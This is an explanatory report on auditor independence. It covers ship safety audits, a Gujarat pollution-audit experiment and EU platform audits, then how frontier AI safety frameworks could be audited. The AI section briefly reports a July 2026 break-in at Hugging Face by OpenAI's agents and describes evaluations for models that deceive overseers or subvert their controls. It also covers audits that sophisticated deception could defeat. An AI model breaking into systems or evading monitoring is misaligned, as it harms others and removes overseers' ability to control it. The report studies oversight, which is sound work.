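Half of the groups interviewed considered ISM certification effective, but most described problems with how recognized organizations carried out audits. Auditors spent too little time on board and often did several other audits on the same visit. Some did not ask the crew to perform an emergency drill, one of the best ways to see whether people understand the procedures. Some accepted thin evidence that a company had corrected a fault.

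Interviewees linked much of this to commercial pressure. The owner pays the recognized organization, which may also earn fees for surveying the same ship, and a dissatisfied owner can move the ship to another flag. Nearly all the groups saw a risk of conflict of interest. A shipping company's representative said of flag states and recognized organizations that "they almost don't want to tell us that we are not complying". Five recognized organizations gave the panel data on major non-conformities they had recorded, but an official of one flag state had never seen a recognized organization raise one.

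These are opinions, and the sample was skewed against the auditors. The panel interviewed only one recognized organization, and four others answered in writing. Interviews also cannot measure how much stricter the same auditors would be if someone else paid them. Researchers in other industries have tested this with experiments.

Flag states are supposed to correct for these pressures. Those in the study said they audited their recognized organizations, analyzed inspection results and could suspend poor performers. One recognized organization, however, described oversight that ranged "from annual visits to nothing at all". The flag states as a group also reported that their ships had performed worse after they delegated certification. This somewhat supports Britain's choice, but the panel gave no figures for the decline, and a government that does its own audits needs enough qualified staff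 in enough ports.

Companies can also weaken an audit. According to one recognized organization, some aim for zero non-conformities, so the master resists every finding. A seafarer in the survey described an office that reviewed several months' safety meetings within minutes of each other, just before an audit. But another recognized organization had clients who quietly hoped the auditor would raise problems they knew about and had not managed to raise themselves.

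### When the records are wrong

Several researchers have found that auditors rely too much on paperwork. Batalden and Sydnes (2015) interviewed 18 people in the industry for a case study of vessels that support offshore platforms. According to the IMO study's summary of their findings, auditors checked compliance mainly by inspecting documents, and some companies shaped their systems to suit the audit instead of the work. Audits usually took place while the ship was at berth, so auditors had little chance to watch it operate. Some auditors also lacked the practical knowledge to judge whether a procedure made the ship safer.

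International rules limit seafarers' working hours and require ships to keep records of rest, but these records can mislead inspectors. In a special port inspection campaign on these rules, at least 90% of ships appeared to comply. Bhatia and colleagues (2024) compared this with a survey of 4,860 seafarers, whose answers implied compliance rates of only 12% to 16%. Tired or angry seafarers may have been more likely to respond, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. Falsified records are another possible explanation, since 14 respondents to the IMO panel's own survey described falsifying them to hide long hours or cope with their workload.

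The inspectors in that campaign were port officers, but an ISM auditor reads the same records. More frequent audits would not catch false entries if each auditor accepted the log. To find them, an auditor has to compare the log with other evidence, such as the ship's port calls, or speak to crew members who do not fear losing their jobs.

### El Faro

The American cargo ship El Faro sank near the Bahamas on October 1, 2015, after sailing into Hurricane Joaquin, killing all 33 people on board. The ship and its operator, TOTE Services, held ISM certificates from the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS), a classification society that audited them on behalf of the US Coast Guard.

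In 2017, the US National Transportation Safety Board placed the main responsibility for the accident on the captain, who did too little to avoid the storm, did not use the latest weather information and called the crew to their emergency stations too late. It also found that the company's poor oversight and inadequate safety management system had contributed. The system did not give the officers the procedures they needed to plan a safe route, prepare for heavy weather, keep the ship watertight or respond to an emergency in a storm.

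A compliance audit alone could have missed these gaps because they were faults in the plan itself. An auditor should still have been able to find them by reading the manual. The Code requires companies to assess risks and prepare for emergencies, and a hurricane is a foreseeable risk on a route between Florida and Puerto Rico.

Besides the ISM audits, ABS carried out many of El Faro's technical inspections under a program that let classification societies do them for the Coast Guard. The Coast Guard's Marine Board of Investigation also found serious weaknesses in this program and in the Coast Guard's oversight of it. The head of the Coast Guard accepted that the oversight had to improve, and in 2018 Congress passed a law requiring closer supervision of the organizations that do this work.

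Better audits might not have saved the ship, because the captain could have ignored a good heavy-weather procedure as well. But the case shows that a company can hold valid certificates for a system with serious gaps, and that a government can delegate inspections without knowing how well its delegates do them.

### What the panel recommended, and what has changed

The IMO panel wanted guidelines that would set time frames for audits and a minimum number of auditors, require auditors to watch emergency drills, and tighten the rules for closing a non-conformity. It also recommended that flag states supervise recognized organizations more closely and that the IMO review the standards for auditors' competence.

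The panel also favored using different organizations for a ship's ISM audit and its technical surveys. Some interviewees objected that an organization that does both knows the ship better, but the panel decided that reducing the conflict of interest mattered far more. Under its proposal, however, the owner would still pay both organizations.

Another recommendation was that ships be audited on board except in exceptional circumstances. Remote audits had spread during the COVID-19 pandemic, and most groups in the study wanted them to stop. The IMO had already said in its 2023 guidelines that remote methods should not fully replace most shipboard audits. An IMO subcommittee finished more detailed guidance in July 2025 (DNV, *IMO III 11*, 2025) and agreed that interim audits should not be fully remote either (IRClass, *III 11 report*).

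The same subcommittee began the wider revision of the guidelines for flag states and companies at its July 2026 session and aims to finish in 2028, according to ABS's *Brief* (2026). At that session, it also worked on making port inspections more consistent and on guidance about port officers' competence (DNV, *IMO III 12*, 2026).

The Code itself will probably stay as it is for now. The panel had proposed amending it to strengthen the duties of top management, protect masters who put safety first, and give seafarers a procedure for reporting violations to the authorities. The International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, opposed amendments at this stage. Its *Proposals to improve the implementation of the ISM Code by Administrations* (2026) argued that the Code was widely regarded as fit for purpose and that the main difficulty was putting it into practice.

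## What happens when the audited company picks and pays the auditor?

Auditors tend to report fewer problems when the company they examine picks and pays them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, auditors hired this way falsely reported 29% of pollution readings as legal, and most of this stopped once researchers changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked. Who paid had a much smaller effect on auditors of clothing and toy factories. Nearly all the first audits of large online platforms in the European Union ended in a negative opinion, which fits the pattern less well.

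### Why bad news is costly for an auditor

A company can rehire a lenient auditor and replace a strict one. This can affect auditors' work even without bribes, because a reputation for leniency brings in clients. An auditor who expects to approve the client anyway can also skip some of the work and charge less. *Oversight in Private Food Safety Auditing* (Lytton and McAllister, 2014) describes food suppliers who want the cheapest certificate they can get, which gives auditors a reason to be less rigorous. *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring* (Short and Toffel) reviews research on several industries and finds that auditors are also more lenient when they have worked with a client for a long time or could sell it other services. Classification societies that audit shipowners' safety systems and limited practice planners who certify an employer's plan have a similar conflict.

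Failed audits are easy to find, but they rarely show that the hiring arrangement caused the failure. According to Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025), Coglianese and Giles examined 95 projects that sold carbon offsets, which companies buy to compensate for their emissions. Earlier researchers had found that these projects significantly overstated their climate benefits. Of the active auditors approved by Verra, the largest voluntary registry, 64% had validated at least one of them. In Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025), Giles called this evidence of a structural problem.

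Verra's *Beyond the Headlines* objects that Coglianese and Giles chose the 95 projects, out of 2,485, because they already knew the projects were bad. That is a fair reason not to use the figure as an error rate, and an auditor who validates many projects will probably approve a bad one eventually. Still, the figure makes it hard to blame the problem on a few rogue firms. Finding out whether the hiring arrangement itself makes auditors lenient would require changing it and seeing whether their reports change.

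### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran such a test with Gujarat's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, the state had required plants with high pollution potential to submit an audit every year. A private auditor visited each plant in the experiment for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and boiler smoke, and reported to the plant and the regulator.

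As safeguards, the scheme required audit teams to renew their certification every two years and barred audit firms from working for the same plant more than three years in a row. Auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one cost about 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common type in the experiment. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

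The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues randomly placed 233 of them under new rules for the 2009 and 2010 audits and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.

2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.

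3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The colleges could not audit these plants themselves, so they were not competing for the work.

4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat ones. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

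Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants still under the old rules, without warning the auditors that this might happen.

#### What the auditors reported

Under the old rules, auditors reported about 85% of readings as within the legal limit, but only about 56% of the repeat readings were. The gap was wider for particles in boiler smoke. Auditors reported 93% of plants as within the limit, but only 41% of the repeat readings were.

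The auditors' numbers also clustered just below the limit. For particles, 73% of their readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors reported, perhaps because writing down a passing number was cheaper than measuring a very low one.

The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. The improvement therefore can't be explained by more honest firms signing up for the experiment. Some false reporting continued under the new rules. Auditors reported 39% of particle readings as just below the limit, but only 14% of the repeat readings fell in that range.

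#### What the plants did

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured pollution at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower under the new rules. J-PAL, the research network to which Duflo and colleagues belong, reports a 28% reduction in air and water pollutants in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The size of the average reduction also depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old rules. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the effect shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had reason to think those readings were genuine.

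The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, so the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is consistent with how the regulator punished violations. Plants only slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities less than 10% of the time when pollution was under one and a half times the limit. It did so more than 70% of the time when pollution exceeded ten times the limit.

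#### What the experiment cannot separate

Every plant under the new rules got all the changes at once, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the central pool, the higher fee or the repeat checks. Two nonrandomized comparisons offer some evidence. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect pay. Auditors also became more accurate at plants under the old rules if the colleges had recently rechecked another of their clients, which suggests that the auditors feared being caught. Duflo and colleagues doubted that higher pay alone would have done much, because an auditor whom nobody checked could keep the extra money.

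Gujarat extended the reforms across the state in 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, and plants pay a fixed price. J-PAL does not mention repeat checks or pay tied to accuracy in its description of the statewide system, so that system may achieve less than the experiment did.

### Is choosing worse than paying?

In Gujarat, the plants under the new rules neither chose nor paid their auditors. Pensamiento and Valdés separated choosing the auditor from paying the auditor in a laboratory experiment, *Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits*. Participants, about 20 years old on average, played firms and auditors. Each auditor saw incomplete evidence about whether a firm treated people responsibly, then reported the firm's practices as good or bad.

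In the first of two studies, auditors gave a good report 74% of the time when the firm had both chosen and paid them, 60% when it had only paid them, and 64% when it had done neither. The auditors whom firms chose seemed to be returning a favor, since they did not have a higher opinion of those firms. Firms also preferred lenient auditors. When a firm had first choice of two auditors, those who had given good reports more than 80% of the time got the job in 65% of cases, compared with 34% to 42% for stricter auditors.

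The differences were smaller in the second study and statistically clear mainly when the evidence against the firm was strong. The experiment also left out an important part of the problem in Gujarat, because participants could not save money by skipping the work. The experiment suggests that taking away a company's choice of auditor matters more than having someone else pay the auditor, but it was a game with small stakes and no long-term relationships.

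### Auditing the factories behind global brands

Brands often hire auditors to check working conditions at the factories that supply them. These audits can fail badly. In 2012, auditors certified that a factory in Pakistan met a respected labor standard, and within weeks a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked emergency exits.

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied what influences the number of violations auditors report. The researchers used records of 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all conducted by one large auditing company between 2004 and 2009. The violations included child labor, excessive working hours and blocked exits, and auditors reported an average of 6.5 violations per audit. The researchers compared different audits of the same factory and adjusted for factors such as the number of auditors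 and how many times the factory had been audited.

| Audit team or arrangement | Difference in reported violations |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent paid, instead of the brand | 8% fewer |
| A team member had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| All-female team, compared with all-male | 6% more |
| Mixed team, compared with all-male | 7% more |
| Each additional training course taken by the best-trained member | 0.14 more per audit |
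| More years at the auditing company | More, but with diminishing gains |
| A team member had a graduate degree | No clear difference |
| Unannounced visit | No clear difference |

Who paid the auditor changed the number of reported violations by about 0.6 per audit, while seven additional training courses changed it by about one. Unlike in Gujarat, where colleges repeated the audits, nobody checked how many violations there really were.

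Short and colleagues also did not assign the payment arrangements at random. Brands nearly always decided who would pay, and according to the researchers' interviews, they did not base the decision on a factory's record. This makes it less likely that the paying factories were simply better.

The result doesn't match the laboratory finding that payment alone makes no difference. Factories that pay may have more influence over the audit in practice, or auditors may hope to win more work from them. The effect may be smaller than in Gujarat because the brands wanted to know about problems that could damage their reputations, so the auditors could not please their customers just by approving every factory.

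### Europe's audits of online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to hire an independent auditor at least once a year (Article 37). These companies must also assess the systemic risks of their own services every year (Article 34), and the act requires them to reduce those risks. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) explains that the company pays for the audit, which covers both its own risk assessment and its other duties under the act.

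The auditor's fee may not depend on the audit's result, and Illinois has adopted the same rule for AI audits. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) points out that the audited company is responsible for ensuring its own auditor is independent. Large audit firms can also subcontract work to specialists, whose ties to the platforms are hard to trace.

#### What the auditors concluded

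The first 19 services published their audit reports in November and December 2024. Accounting and consulting firms conducted most of the audits. The auditors checked the services against 178 obligations, according to Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes*. *From regulation to reality*, an article in *Compact* by staff of the accounting firm KPMG, reports that 18 services received an adverse or qualified opinion. An auditor gives an adverse opinion when it finds that the company did not comply, and a qualified opinion when it finds that the company complied except in specified respects.

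These results show that auditors will sometimes criticize the companies that pay them. One likely reason is that the reports are public. European regulators can also demand the underlying data, whereas Gujarat's regulator gave audit reports only a cursory review. But with 178 obligations to check, even a fairly lenient auditor would probably find a failure somewhere, so the number of negative opinions does not show whether auditors were strict about the duties that matter most.

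Critics have questioned the depth of the audits. Zornetta (2026) analyzed all 19 reports and found significant difficulties in how auditors verified the platforms' transparency. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) notes that some reports disclosed compliance benchmarks that the platforms had defined themselves. If an auditor accepts such a benchmark without question, a platform can pass by setting it low. The KPMG staff were more positive, writing that platforms had done a great deal of work to comply but "cannot rest". KPMG sells audit and advisory services, so it has an interest in the system's reputation.

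#### X changes its auditor

FTI Consulting, which audited the social network X, was more critical than most auditors. Some of its unfavorable findings concerned duties that the European Commission was already investigating. X then hired a different auditor, BDO. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement* (2025) interprets the change as a way to avoid acting on FTI's recommendations. X may have had other reasons, such as price, but other auditors could reasonably conclude that a harsh report might lose them a client.

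The second round of reports, published in November 2025, covered 23 services. Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten (2026) of KPMG found that it again revealed challenges with transparency.

### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct way for a government to weaken a company's influence over its auditor is to assign the auditor, as California's ASSURE Act would do with evaluators at AI companies. The main drawback is that the auditor may be a poor match. Gujarat's audits were standardized, so any certified firm could do them, but an auditor may need months to understand a complicated business. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year in such cases. Assignment also gives power to officials, who might favor certain firms. Gujarat avoids this by having software choose the auditor.

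Paying auditors from a common pool removes the financial link between an auditor and a particular client, but someone still has to set the fee. If it is too low, auditors will do less thorough work, and if it is too high, whoever funds the pool will waste money. The flat fee in the Gujarat experiment was nearly twice what plants normally paid. Duflo and colleagues estimated that the whole package cost about $1,300 per plant, including some of the plants' spending on pollution control, and that the reduction in pollution was worth about $7,300, but they called these figures "far from definitive".

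Rotation is easier to introduce, since a law only has to limit how long an auditor can serve the same client. Short and colleagues recommend rotating the individual auditors who visit a factory, but managers at auditing companies told them that returning auditors work faster, so rotation would make audits more expensive. Rotation may also achieve little, since audits by returning auditors reported only 4% fewer violations and Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent widespread false reporting. A company that must change auditors can still choose another lenient one. A guaranteed term of several years would better protect an auditor like FTI from losing a client after one critical report, but it would also give the auditor and client more time to become close.

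Repeat checks make it riskier for an auditor to lie. Gujarat could already decertify dishonest auditors, but the threat was weak because hardly anyone checked their readings. The government has to pay for the second visit and find qualified people with no stake in the result. Duflo and colleagues warn that these checkers might eventually collude with the auditors. Repeat checks work best on things that can be measured twice. If two people measure the same pollutant in similar conditions and get very different results, one of them has probably made a mistake or lied. But two honest reviewers can easily disagree about whether a written risk assessment is adequate.

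Lawmakers could also make auditors liable for careless work. *Exposing Private Third-Party Food Safety Auditors to Civil Liability for Negligence* considers this for the food industry. An auditor who might have to compensate people made ill by contaminated food has a reason to risk annoying a client. But auditors would need insurance and would probably raise their fees to cover it. Some might write vaguer reports or turn away the riskiest companies, which most need a careful audit. Victims would also have to show that a competent auditor would have found the problem, and could usually sue only after they were harmed.

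## What would an audit of a frontier AI safety framework examine?

An auditor would turn the promises in a developer's framework into specific criteria, look for evidence that the developer met them, and report the results in two versions, one public and one confidential. How much the audit reveals depends on how precisely the developer worded its promises and how much it lets the auditor see. Outside reviewers gained much deeper access to leading developers in 2026, but they have mostly used it to study models and the developers' own risk assessments. Few have checked whether a developer followed its framework.

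### One promise, from contract to report

The company in the earlier example promises to test every new model for its ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, and to finish the test before release. In this hypothetical audit, the company reports that it released 12 models during the year.

The audit starts with a contract that sets the scope, the period covered and the auditor's access. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods and to be free to widen the inquiry if they find something important. If the contract is narrow, a company can meet the wording of a commitment without fulfilling its purpose.

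Next, someone has to turn the promise into criteria. The framework doesn't define a "new" model, so the auditor and the company agree that the term includes any version with further training or weaker safeguards. They also agree that the company must have tested the version it released, and finished testing before any outside user had access. Homewood and colleagues suggest that the company, or a firm it hires, write such criteria before the review. This saves the auditor time, but a company can set itself easy criteria, as some platforms may have done in the first audits under the EU's Digital Services Act. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors define the criteria.

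The auditor then gathers evidence, which Homewood and colleagues sort into four groups:

- Structural sources, such as organization charts and board minutes, describe how the company intends to govern itself.
- Procedural sources, such as internal reports and approval emails, show how it puts those intentions into practice.
- Operational sources include staff interviews and meetings that the auditor attends.
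- Technical sources include test results, system logs and the models themselves.

The auditor compares the company's list of releases with logs of the models its servers ran for customers. The logs contain a thirteenth model, a version with fewer filters for one large customer. The auditor also asks the engineers who ran the tests what usually happens when a test is late. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that auditors mainly need access to people, and that having a million documents is no more useful to them than having none.

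Checking dates takes little effort, so the auditor does it for all 13 models. Rerunning a test takes experts and computing power, so the auditor reruns only four. If two of the 12 original results were wrong, a random sample of four would miss both about 42% of the time. The auditor might therefore always include the most capable models and choose the rest at random. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, uses the term "confirmatory assessment" both for rerunning tests and for reviewing the developer's methods without repeating the tests.

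| Criterion | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The list of releases is complete | The list and the server logs | Not met: one customer's version was missing |
| Every model has a test result from before its release | Test records for all 13 models | Met for 12; the customer's version had no test |
| The company tested the version it released | Version numbers in the test and release records | Met for 11; the company trained one model for three more weeks after its test |
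| The results are reproducible | The auditor's four reruns | Met |

The auditor now has to judge the two failures. The company says the extra three weeks of training only changed the model's writing style. The auditor tests the released version and gets almost the same score, so the company broke its promise but probably did little harm. The customer's version is more serious because it lacked the filters that block questions about dangerous pathogens. The company argues that the customer's version was not a new model, but under the agreed criteria it was. Brundage and colleagues would let the company correct factual errors in the draft report and record its objections, but not influence the conclusion.

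The confidential report goes to the company's executives and board, and sometimes to a regulator. It names the customer and includes the test questions, scores and log entries. In the public report, the auditor states that the company kept its promise for 11 of 13 models, describes both failures, and lists what the audit did not cover. The auditor has good reason to leave out test questions that could help a person make a weapon, but should still disclose that a model went untested.

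### Promises that leave nothing to audit

Suppose the company had promised only to "apply appropriate safeguards" to models with dangerous biological knowledge. A filter that stops half of all dangerous requests would satisfy this promise if the company considered it appropriate, and having no filter might satisfy it too. An auditor could check, at most, whether anyone at the company had thought about which safeguards were appropriate.

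An auditor could check a developer's promise that its filter will refuse at least 95% of 500 dangerous requests written by outside biologists, and that a named executive will approve the result before release. The auditor would count the refusals and look for a record of the approval. An adequacy review would assess whether 95% is high enough.

Homewood and colleagues found vague commitments in real frameworks. Anthropic wrote that it "may also solicit external expert input" before some decisions, which it could satisfy without consulting anyone. OpenAI's first framework called its own risk thresholds "speculative". Homewood and colleagues recommend that companies state which conditions trigger which actions, and that reviewers list every commitment that is too unclear to check. Frameworks have become more complete since then, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*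 (2026) still found that they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and clear decision authority. If a framework doesn't name a decision-maker, an auditor can't tell whose approval to look for.

An audit's findings can depend on how a framework is worded, as a dispute over one OpenAI model shows. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classified as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that under OpenAI's framework, this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions. The dispute is over whether the clause requiring those safeguards applied to this model. An auditor could not settle that from logs, however complete, without first deciding what the clause meant.

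An auditor can point out a vague clause but can't make the company rewrite it, and the penalties for breaking a framework discourage precision.

### Six choices in designing a review

When Homewood and colleagues wrote their paper in May 2025, Anthropic and the Emirati AI company G42 had committed to commissioning reviews of their compliance, but there seemed to be no practical guidance on how to do one. The paper sets out six questions and suggests a light, a medium and a thorough answer to each.

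| Question | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the review? | A Big Four accounting firm | An accounting firm and an AI evaluation firm | An accounting firm and experts in several fields |
| What evidence do they use? | Structural sources | Structural and procedural sources, and staff interviews | All four groups of sources |
| How do they judge compliance? | They grade the framework's commitments as written | They check a short list of controls | They check a detailed list of controls |
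| What do outsiders learn? | That a review took place | The public learns the overall result; key customers, industry bodies and officials get a summary | The public gets the summary; key outsiders get the details |
| What happens if the company fails? | Nothing has to wait | Some activities wait until the company complies in a few key areas | Some activities wait until it complies in a wider set of key areas |
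| When do reviews happen? | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

A control is a specific policy, process or technical measure that a company uses to manage a risk. Homewood and colleagues give an example based on a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe. The company aims to keep the safety case accurate after releasing the model. The reviewer asks five yes-or-no questions, such as whether two employees are responsible for monitoring the safety case and whether the company reviews possible threats every quarter. These questions are easy to answer, but a company could pass all five even if its safety case is wrong.

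Reviewers could also rate how mature each process is on a five-level scale, from improvised to continuously improving. Homewood and colleagues think this probably goes beyond what a compliance review needs.

Some of the choices depend on each other. A detailed list of controls is of little use to a reviewer who sees only organization charts and board minutes. Staff may also follow the rules more carefully when they expect a review. Holding the review just before a release means that extra care comes when it matters most, but it may delay the release. Homewood and colleagues consider the first two columns within reach for a leading developer's first review. They were writing about voluntary reviews, but Illinois's audit law rules out the lightest options on disclosure and timing.

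#### Benefits and costs

Homewood and colleagues expect reviews to improve compliance, partly because research on other workplaces has found that people perform better when they expect an audit. Employees may also tell a reviewer about problems they have not raised with senior managers. A review can inform the company's board and reassure competitors. Some developers define acceptable risk partly by what their rivals have released, so evidence that a rival is keeping its promises might reduce the pressure on them to cut corners.

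An audit requires fees and staff time, which burden small companies most. A reviewer can also be wrong, either creating false confidence by passing a company that has broken its framework or unfairly damaging the reputation of one that has complied. Employees may withhold information if they fear retaliation or if their pay depends on the company's value. Lawyers also have reason to be cautious, because a written finding that the company knew about a danger and did nothing could help prove negligence in court.

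### How much confidence an audit can give

Frontier AI auditing, as Brundage and colleagues use the term, goes further than a compliance review. An outside auditor rigorously checks whether a developer's safety and security claims are true, and also measures its systems and practices against relevant standards, including regulations, industry best practice and the company's own framework. Both tasks require deep but secure access to information that the company does not publish.

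Brundage and colleagues use four AI Assurance Levels to describe how much confidence an audit justifies. Their cost and readiness estimates date from January 2026, and they call the costs very uncertain.

| Level | Typical time and access | What the auditor can find | What the auditor can miss | Cost and readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of a model, a few internal documents and interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in the documents | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000; already possible |
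| 2: Moderate | Months; some of the model's inner workings, samples of training logs, interviews across teams | Careless practice; selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs | $1 million or more; expected by mid-2026 |
| 3: High | Several years; every model, system and decision, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Sophisticated deception that defeats the monitoring | Several million dollars a year; possibly early 2027 |
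| 4: Very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year; possibly late 2027 |

A Level 1 auditor largely takes the company's word, and in the hypothetical audit would probably have accepted the list of 12 releases. A Level 2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence and might have found the customer's version, if it was in the records the auditor sampled. A Level 3 auditor could examine all the records, and a Level 4 auditor should be able to tell if someone had altered them.

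An audit's level describes how reliable its finding is, so a Level 3 audit could conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards are poor. Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. Several of Brundage's coauthors work for organizations that might carry out these audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce.

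In December 2025, most outside evaluators had no more access than an ordinary customer. They focused on what models could do and paid little attention to how companies managed risk. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first Level 1 audits.

### What outside reviewers have examined

In 2025, outside access mostly meant testing models before release rather than auditing compliance. OpenAI, for example, gave outside testers early versions of its o3 model as well as the final release candidates, according to its answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). For GPT-5, outside teams tested abilities such as working alone for long periods, deceiving overseers, planning laboratory work and carrying out cyberattacks, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*.

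Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model also misses some of the worst risks. A model can cause harm inside the company long before release, and the danger depends partly on whether the company's monitoring covers every use of the model. The paper cites the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, where the problem arose much earlier in development than outside testers usually get access.

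METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came closer to an audit of companies. The participating developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each developer and then a public one. The developers decided which non-public information could appear in the public report, so readers cannot tell how much METR had to leave out.

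#### Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic gave a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that METR had already reviewed several of the company's risk reports and would publish the results of its new assessments. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

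#### OpenAI

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on November 16, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a specific task:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert their own controls, and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the access as "scoped".
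- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behavior such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date (training in which a model learns from rewards).
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

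Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the program but points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers also think the program falls far short of Altman's promise.

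Under an unusual rule in its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo Research cannot publish what OpenAI employees say in interviews unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from careless remarks by its staff, but it could also keep a true account of a skipped test out of the report.

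None of these four assessments mainly checks whether OpenAI followed its framework. OpenAI presents them as fulfilling its commitments under the voluntary White House accord. At a later meeting with the Trump administration, the accord's signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31 and to put minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls in place by January 31, 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). An auditor could therefore start work before the company has some of the standards an audit would test.

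### Security and trade secrets

Developers limit what auditors see and publish because the details could help attackers or competitors. Homewood and colleagues describe how an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a weakness during a security review and later used it to access data stored by the bank Capital One.

Other industries have found ways to share secrets with outsiders. Companies negotiating a merger often use "clean teams", whose members can read confidential files but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. An AI developer can vet auditors, give each one only the files they need, record what they open, and keep the most sensitive documents in a supervised room.

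Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees them can train its next model to answer them. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that lets an evaluator test a model while hiding each side's confidential material from the other, but Brundage and colleagues report that the trials used only small systems outside normal operation. They also recommend that if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor draw an unfavorable conclusion, as financial auditors can.

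Redaction is more contentious. Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI lets the company request the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion. OpenAI can't request a removal simply because a finding is unfavorable, and Apollo Research can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a similar limit. Chiodo told Krywko that a company that reserves a right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety", and Lilian Edwards, an emeritus law professor at Newcastle University, expects redactions to be a commercial and political matter. Publishing everything would be reckless when the evidence includes questions about biological weapons. But the critics are right that the public can't tell whether a redaction is justified or merely suits the company unless someone independent of the company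 reads both the full and redacted versions.

Developers may also want to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before the findings appear. A delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could use, but less sense for a broken promise, such as a promised test that the company never ran, because publishing that fact gives attackers little help.

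### How quickly findings go out of date

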